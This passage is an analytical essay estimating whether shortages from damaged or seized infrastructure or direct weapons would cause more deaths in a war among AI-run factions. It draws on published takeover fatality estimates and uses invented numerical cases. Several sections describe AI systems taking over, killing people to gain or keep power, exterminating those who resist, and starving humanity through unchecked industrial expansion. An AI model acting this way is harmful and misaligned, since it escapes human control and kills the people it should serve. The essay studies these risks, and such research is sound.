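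The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf were a small test of this. Those data centres support services such as banking and health care, and Amazon's customers worldwide include many government departments. Yet Fortune reported that the disruption in March 2026 seemed localised and limited, and there appears to be no documented death from it. Amazon urged customers to move their work to data centres in other regions, which was possible because those regions were intact. Puerto Rico could similarly get diesel and repair crews from the mainland after Hurricane Maria. A war that hit data centres on several continents would leave fewer places to move to, and the computers used to fight it might have no capacity to spare.

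Sienicki and Sienicki describe two ways a small failure could become a very large one. Several services may share a weakness and break down under the same conditions, or a failure in one may start a cascade. A shared weakness caused the disruption of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, grounded flights and forced hospitals to postpone operations. Most affected organisations recovered within days, because technicians could fix the machines one by one.

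A shared weakness can make failures more dangerous without making them more frequent. Suppose that ten cities each use an AI system to manage their water supply, and that each system has a 1% chance of failing in any month. If the systems have nothing in common, the chance of all ten failing in the same month is practically zero. If all ten run on the same model and fail only because of the same flaw, the chance is 1%. Each city is equally likely to lose its water in both cases, but the other cities can send tankers only if they still have water themselves.

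Sienicki and Sienicki describe cascades in which each failure makes the earlier ones harder to repair. If telephones and data links fail, emergency services can't coordinate, repairs take longer and the links stay down. A country might still have the engineers, equipment and fuel it needs but be unable to get them to the right places. Backups can fail too if they depend on the same communications as the systems they are meant to replace.

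Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against assuming that a local failure will spread. "Interconnection alone does not establish that propagation will occur," they write, and two services that fail at the same time may simply share a cause. Alternative suppliers, independent operators and emergency procedures can stop a failure from spreading. In the Polish attacks, the wind and solar farms were on the same grid as millions of homes, yet nobody lost power. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability that a local failure would become global, but they set out what someone would have to show before claiming that it would.

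Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* gives a fictional example of such a collapse. State-backed hackers release a virus against an enemy's financial services. The virus spreads through a worldwide network of AI systems into health care, commerce and defence, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services. Recovery is slow because experts have to rebuild or replace the damaged systems.

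Martin rates this kind of decay as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, because it has no obvious path to existential catastrophe. Those ratings are based on intuition and measure the chance that humanity would lose its long-term future, so a disaster that killed several million people could still get a low score.

The best protection is being able to manage without the AI. A hospital that still has a paper system and staff who know how to use it can keep treating patients, if more slowly. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may have the right to switch off an AI system but be unable to, because it has lost the alternative. Companies that save money by dismissing the people who used to do the work would be the most exposed. It is hard to predict how common this will be by the time of any war.

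### Restraint and repair

A faction that expects to win has a good reason to leave power stations and factories standing, because it will soon own them. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a standard model in which two sides fight over a fixed stock of resources and the fighting destroys part of it. If each side has an even chance of winning and the war destroys 20% of the stock, each can expect:

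0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4

If the two sides shared the stock equally, each would get 0.5. If they fought and the war destroyed 60% of it, each could expect only 0.2. The more destructive the war, the more both sides gain by settling, or at least by sparing industry while they fight. Civilians who depended on that industry would also benefit, even if neither side intended it.

A second model in the same paper shows why restraint can break down. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it expects its enemy to do the same. A losing faction may also prefer to wreck what it can't keep. In 1941, retreating Soviet troops blew up the hydroelectric dam on the Dnieper to keep it from the Germans.

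Goldstein expects that in a war between AI and humanity, the two sides would find it hard to agree on limits because they have so little in common. Armies spare civilians and farms partly because they have their own to lose, and AI systems may have neither. Two AI-run factions would have more in common, since both would own data centres and power stations, and they might agree not to attack these. But if neither faction had people it wanted to protect, civilians would be safe only if they lived near something both sides wanted to keep. Goldstein also notes that data centres may be in cities, where attacking them could kill a great many people directly.

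Machines might also repair damage much faster than people do. Robots could work day and night, in the cold and under fire, and automated factories might turn out spare parts that now take years to arrive. Whether this helped during the war would depend on how much faster the attacks came as well. Suppose that each week attacks knock out 5% of the generating capacity still working, and crews restore 20% of what is broken. The share out of action settles at:

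5 ÷ (5 + 20) = 20%

If AI doubles the speed of both, the share stays at 20%. If attacks become four times as fast and repairs only twice as fast, it rises to a third:

20 ÷ (20 + 40) = 33%

Drones are quicker to build than power stations, so attacks could easily speed up more than repairs. Once the fighting stopped, a blackout that could now last a year might be over in weeks with faster repairs. Each faction would probably reconnect its own data centres and factories first. Civilians would have to wait unless the people in charge gave them higher priority or the factions still needed their work.

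## Infrastructure or weapons: which would kill more

Whether more people died of shortages or of attacks would depend largely on how long civilians went without power and food, and on which weapons the factions used in the meantime. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for a war between AI-run factions. The best-known guesses about mass death from AI concern an AI takeover and include no separate figure for deaths from failed infrastructure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions both new weapons and a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure, but doesn't rank them. The expert survey in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) puts cyberattacks and weapons in a single category.

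### Greenblatt's estimate for a takeover

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at that AI safety organisation, guessed that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average and had about a 25% chance of causing extinction. If humanity survived, he expected about 35% of people to die, which gives the first figure:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

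He considered three causes.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Average share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial expansion has not already caused it | About 25%, on the same condition |
| A wish to kill people | 4% | No figure, but an 8% chance of many deaths |

Industrial expansion kills people when AI systems build so much that the Earth becomes unlivable, for instance by boiling the oceans. Deaths from the takeover itself are those that help AI systems gain or keep power, and those that occur in failed attempts. A wish to kill could arise if training left an AI with strong preferences about people.

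Deaths from failed infrastructure could count as takeover deaths if AI systems blacked out a country to weaken its resistance, or as industrial expansion deaths if they took a city's electricity for their factories. Greenblatt attributes more than half of the expected deaths to industrial expansion, so he clearly thinks AI could kill billions of people without using weapons against them. But industrial expansion could also kill people by boiling the oceans, which is a very different danger from a failed grid, and his figures don't show how many people would die from a power cut.

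His figure for industrial expansion depends mainly on whether AI systems would care about people at all. Like Christiano, he thinks that keeping everyone alive would cost them very little, so even a very weak motive could be enough. He put the chance of such a motive at about 85% and the chance that it would be enough at about 80%:

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

That leaves a 32% chance that nothing protects people. Greenblatt lowered this to about 25% because AI systems might care a lot about people or might not want to expand quickly. One reader of his post put the chance of even a weak motive at no more than 10 to 15%. At 15%, the same multiplication gives an 88% chance that nothing protects people. Greenblatt called his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. In a later comment, he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to perhaps 35%.

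### Levin's estimate: almost nobody or almost everybody

Levin, another writer on AI, replied in 2026 that a death toll of around half of humanity was unlikely. Levin gave a 29% chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone or nearly everyone, an 8% chance that it would kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it would kill fewer than 1%. These figures include futures in which AI never takes over. If it did take over, Levin expected about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

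Levin gave four reasons. First, people would fight back if AI were making the planet unlivable, and an AI that was winning would then have a motive to exterminate them. Second, societies tend to hold out until their defences fail, and then deaths rise very fast. Third, Levin compared the range of possible death tolls to those of airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Fourth, an AI might behave irrationally and kill people even if sparing them would take few resources.

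The comparison with airliners is weak. Passengers are in one place and hit the ground at the same speed, while a country's people are spread out and have different amounts of food. Famines and sieges often kill an intermediate share of a population. The siege of Leningrad, for instance, killed about a third of the trapped civilians. Levin's argument is more convincing for an AI that could reach people everywhere and wanted them dead.

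The point about defences matters more here because Levin's examples include hospitals, electric grids and supply chains. Levin argues that deaths can rise more than tenfold when hospitals are overwhelmed in a pandemic. If a faction spread a disease after the hospitals had lost power, the blackout would make the weapon deadlier, and it would be hard to say whether the blackout or the disease had killed a patient.

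### Why a war could turn out differently

Neither Greenblatt nor Levin was estimating deaths in a war between AI-run factions. Such a war might have human leaders on both sides and might end without AI seizing all power.

Greenblatt gives competition as one reason a weak motive to keep people alive might not be enough. If several AI systems were in an industrial race and couldn't reach an agreement, any that spared resources for people might fall behind. This is close to Christiano's argument that warring AI systems may have to take what people need. Greenblatt also thought that having many rogue AIs would make it more likely that one of them would gain from killing on a huge scale, for instance with a pandemic. A war could therefore increase deaths from both shortages and weapons, but we can't tell from his estimate which would increase more.

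In 2023, Christiano guessed there was a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He attributed 11 percentage points to an AI takeover and 9 to other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. He said he had only thought about most of these numbers in passing, and he did not divide the 9 points between deaths caused directly by weapons and deaths in the aftermath.

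In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader worried that an AI might start a nuclear war to take over quickly, especially if it had rivals. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill fewer than a billion people directly and less than a quarter of humanity (about two billion people) in total. At those upper limits, about half of the deaths would be indirect. He saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. His view looks too optimistic for the largest wars, given the crop model in which 150 million tonnes of soot cut the world's maize harvest by 80%.

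### Three invented cases

The indirect share is the number of indirect deaths divided by all deaths from the war:

indirect share = indirect deaths ÷ (indirect deaths + direct deaths)

Take an invented country of 300 million people in which weapons kill 1 million. The whole country loses power for 30 days, and people die at 7 per million person-days, slightly below the rate in the 2025 Iberian blackout:

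300 million people × 30 days × 7 per million = 63,000 indirect deaths

63,000 ÷ (63,000 + 1,000,000) = 6%

Now suppose instead that the power stays off for a year, food deliveries collapse and 10% of the population dies as a result. Weapons still kill 1 million:

30 million ÷ (30 million + 1 million) = 97%

Finally, suppose that in addition to that collapse a faction uses a pathogen as a weapon, and it kills 100 million people:

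30 million ÷ (30 million + 1 million + 100 million) = 23%

These cases are illustrations, not forecasts, because none of their inputs comes from a model of an AI war and each case assumes a death toll that a forecast would have to explain. They still cover much of the range seen in past wars, where the indirect share of deaths ran from about 10% in the first 15 months of the war in Gaza to about 98% in besieged Leningrad.

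The year-long collapse lasts longer than the month-long outage and kills people at a much higher daily rate. The table separates these two effects. The middle rows use the short-blackout death rate for a whole year and the death rate from the Dutch famine of 1944–45.

| Outage | Deaths per million person-days | Indirect deaths | Indirect share if weapons kill 1 million | Indirect share if weapons and a pathogen kill 101 million |
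|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7 | 63,000 | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 year | 7 | 770,000 | 43% | 0.8% |
| 1 year | 26 | 2.8 million | 74% | 3% |
| 1 year | 274 | 30 million | 97% | 23% |

A year without power would not be enough to make most deaths indirect if people kept dying at the rate seen in short blackouts. Shortages of food, water or medicine would have to raise that rate. At 7 deaths per million person-days, it would take 476 days for indirect deaths to reach 1 million:

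1 million ÷ (300 million × 7 per million) = 476 days

At the Dutch rate it would take about 128 days, and at the rate in the year-long collapse, 12 days. The 12-day figure is too low for a real collapse, because people would eat stored food first and most deaths would come later in the year.

The pathogen case also counts some people twice. If the disease killed 100 million people early on, only about 200 million would be left to face the shortages. If 10% of those died, there would be 20 million indirect deaths, and the indirect share would fall to 17%. But an epidemic could also kill the people who run power stations and drive lorries, which would make the collapse worse. And if half of those who died of the disease would have survived had hospitals been working, counting them as indirect deaths would raise the share from 23% to 61%. Under the usual rule they are still direct deaths, as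 is the death of a wounded man when the operating theatre has no power.

### What the answer depends on

Outside help can reduce indirect deaths from the same attack. If deaths were spread evenly over the year-long collapse and foreign relief ended the shortages after 60 days, they would kill about 4.9 million people instead of 30 million. Indirect deaths would still make up 83% of the total. In practice, relief after 60 days would probably save even more people, because famine deaths would only just be starting. A war across several continents could prevent such help, since the countries best able to send food might be fighting or short of power themselves.

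Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the harm from an infrastructure failure also depends on which functions are lost, for how long, and what alternatives people have. If someone kept waterworks, dialysis clinics, flour mills and grain trains running while homes had no power for a year, the indirect death toll might be closer to 1% than 10%. If a faction repaired only its own data centres and factories, a blackout of the same length could be far deadlier.

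The choice of weapons matters as much as any of this. Drones that mostly destroy other machines might kill few civilians, while nuclear weapons or a pathogen could kill tens of millions within weeks. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a large nuclear attack on military and economic targets would kill 70 to 160 million Americans in the first 30 days. If another 30 million died indirectly, indirect deaths would make up 16 to 30% of the total.

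But weapons that kill many people directly can also destroy what the survivors need. In *Nuclear Crash*, about 87% of the deaths from the simulated attack on fuel supplies were indirect. An analyst who adds bigger weapons therefore can't assume the indirect toll stays at 30 million.

### When supplies are taken

Suppose a faction takes a region's electricity and diesel to build drones. The power stations and railways still work, but the region's food rots and people starve. Strictly speaking, neither infrastructure failure nor a weapon caused these deaths.

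*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an extreme version in which robots come to do nearly all the work and make up most of the world's consumers. Covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people eventually starve. As in Amartya Sen's account of famine, they lose the means to get food. Machines kill people who violently resist, but the paper calls the outcome unintentional because nobody set out to kill humanity.

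Their classification depends on intent. As in the legal doctrine of transferred intent, they count the whole event as intentional if someone tries to kill part of a population and nearly everyone dies as a result. By that standard, deaths from hunger after a deliberate massacre would count as part of the massacre. Like the United Nations rule on intentional starvation, this standard helps to assign blame but not to estimate how people would die.

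Deaths from seized supplies are therefore indirect deaths. Losing diesel to a faction's army has the same effect on people as losing it to a bombed refinery. It still makes sense to record these deaths separately from those caused by destroyed equipment, because civilians can get a seized power station back much sooner than a ruined one.

The distinction can change the answer a lot. Suppose that in the year-long collapse 20 million people die because a faction took their supplies and 10 million because attacks destroyed equipment. Indirect deaths are still 97% of the total, but deaths from broken infrastructure are only 32%. Anyone who says infrastructure would kill more people than weapons needs to say which figure they mean.

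Deaths from boiling oceans fit neither category. No weapon would cause them, and the heat would kill people whether or not they had electricity, so they would not be due to failed or diverted infrastructure either. They would need a category of their own, because counting them as infrastructure deaths would wrongly treat Greenblatt's estimate as evidence about blackouts.

### The best case for infrastructure

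Indirect deaths can outnumber direct ones even when shortages kill only a small part of the population. In the invented country, weapons kill 1 million people, so shortages would cause more deaths than weapons if they killed just over 0.33% of the population. Everyone needs water and food, but most civilians might never be near anything a faction wanted to bomb. A war fought mainly between machines could kill few people directly but still wreck or use up the electricity supply that both sides shared with civilians.

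Such a war could also cut off the kind of outside help that kept death tolls down in Puerto Rico and Ukraine. If civilians went many months without power or relief, hunger and untreated disease could easily kill more people than drones had.

Forecasters also tend to rank infrastructure near the top as a cause of smaller disasters. In a May and June 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median AI expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. This is only weak evidence that infrastructure would kill more than weapons, because an expensive blackout that killed nobody could qualify. A cause that forecasters expected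 less often could also kill far more people.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from the US Marine Corps University, describes an extreme case in a fictional story. An American and a Chinese AI destroy each other without directly harming any people, but nearly all advanced technology stops working within hours. Any deaths that followed would be indirect. The story assumes this outcome, so it illustrates the possibility but is not evidence that it is likely.

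### The best case for weapons

Weapons can kill people much faster than starvation does. If a war lasts a few weeks and essential services return soon afterwards, most indirect deaths will be among patients who depend on machines or medicines. In the United States, 2.5 million people are on dialysis or have type 1 diabetes. A pathogen or a large nuclear attack could kill many times that number of Americans in the same few weeks.

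In Critch and Tsimerman's stories about armed conflict, weapons are also the main cause of death. In one, countries program their drones to attack automatically whenever an enemy crosses certain lines, and the counterattacks grow into a world war that kills almost everyone. In another, robotics companies fight governments until one company vaccinates its own staff against a pathogen and releases it, killing most people within months. Mass starvation is the main cause of death only in the story where machines take over the economy peacefully. But Critch and Tsimerman were looking for ways nearly everyone might die, which favours weapons that can reach everyone. A war that killed 2% of the population would fall outside their scope, and its deaths might be mostly indirect.

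The strongest argument that weapons would kill more people may be about motive. A faction that wanted civilians dead would probably not rely on a blackout, because people can survive one with stored food and improvised repairs. If a faction cared even slightly about civilians, it could keep water and grain moving with little effort. Mass death from shortages is most likely if the factions are indifferent to whether civilians survive, or if they try to help and fail.

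The Bengal famine of 1943 fits that narrower set of motives. British officials took away boats there to stop a Japanese invasion, not to starve anyone, and the famine killed far more people in Bengal than Japanese bombs did.
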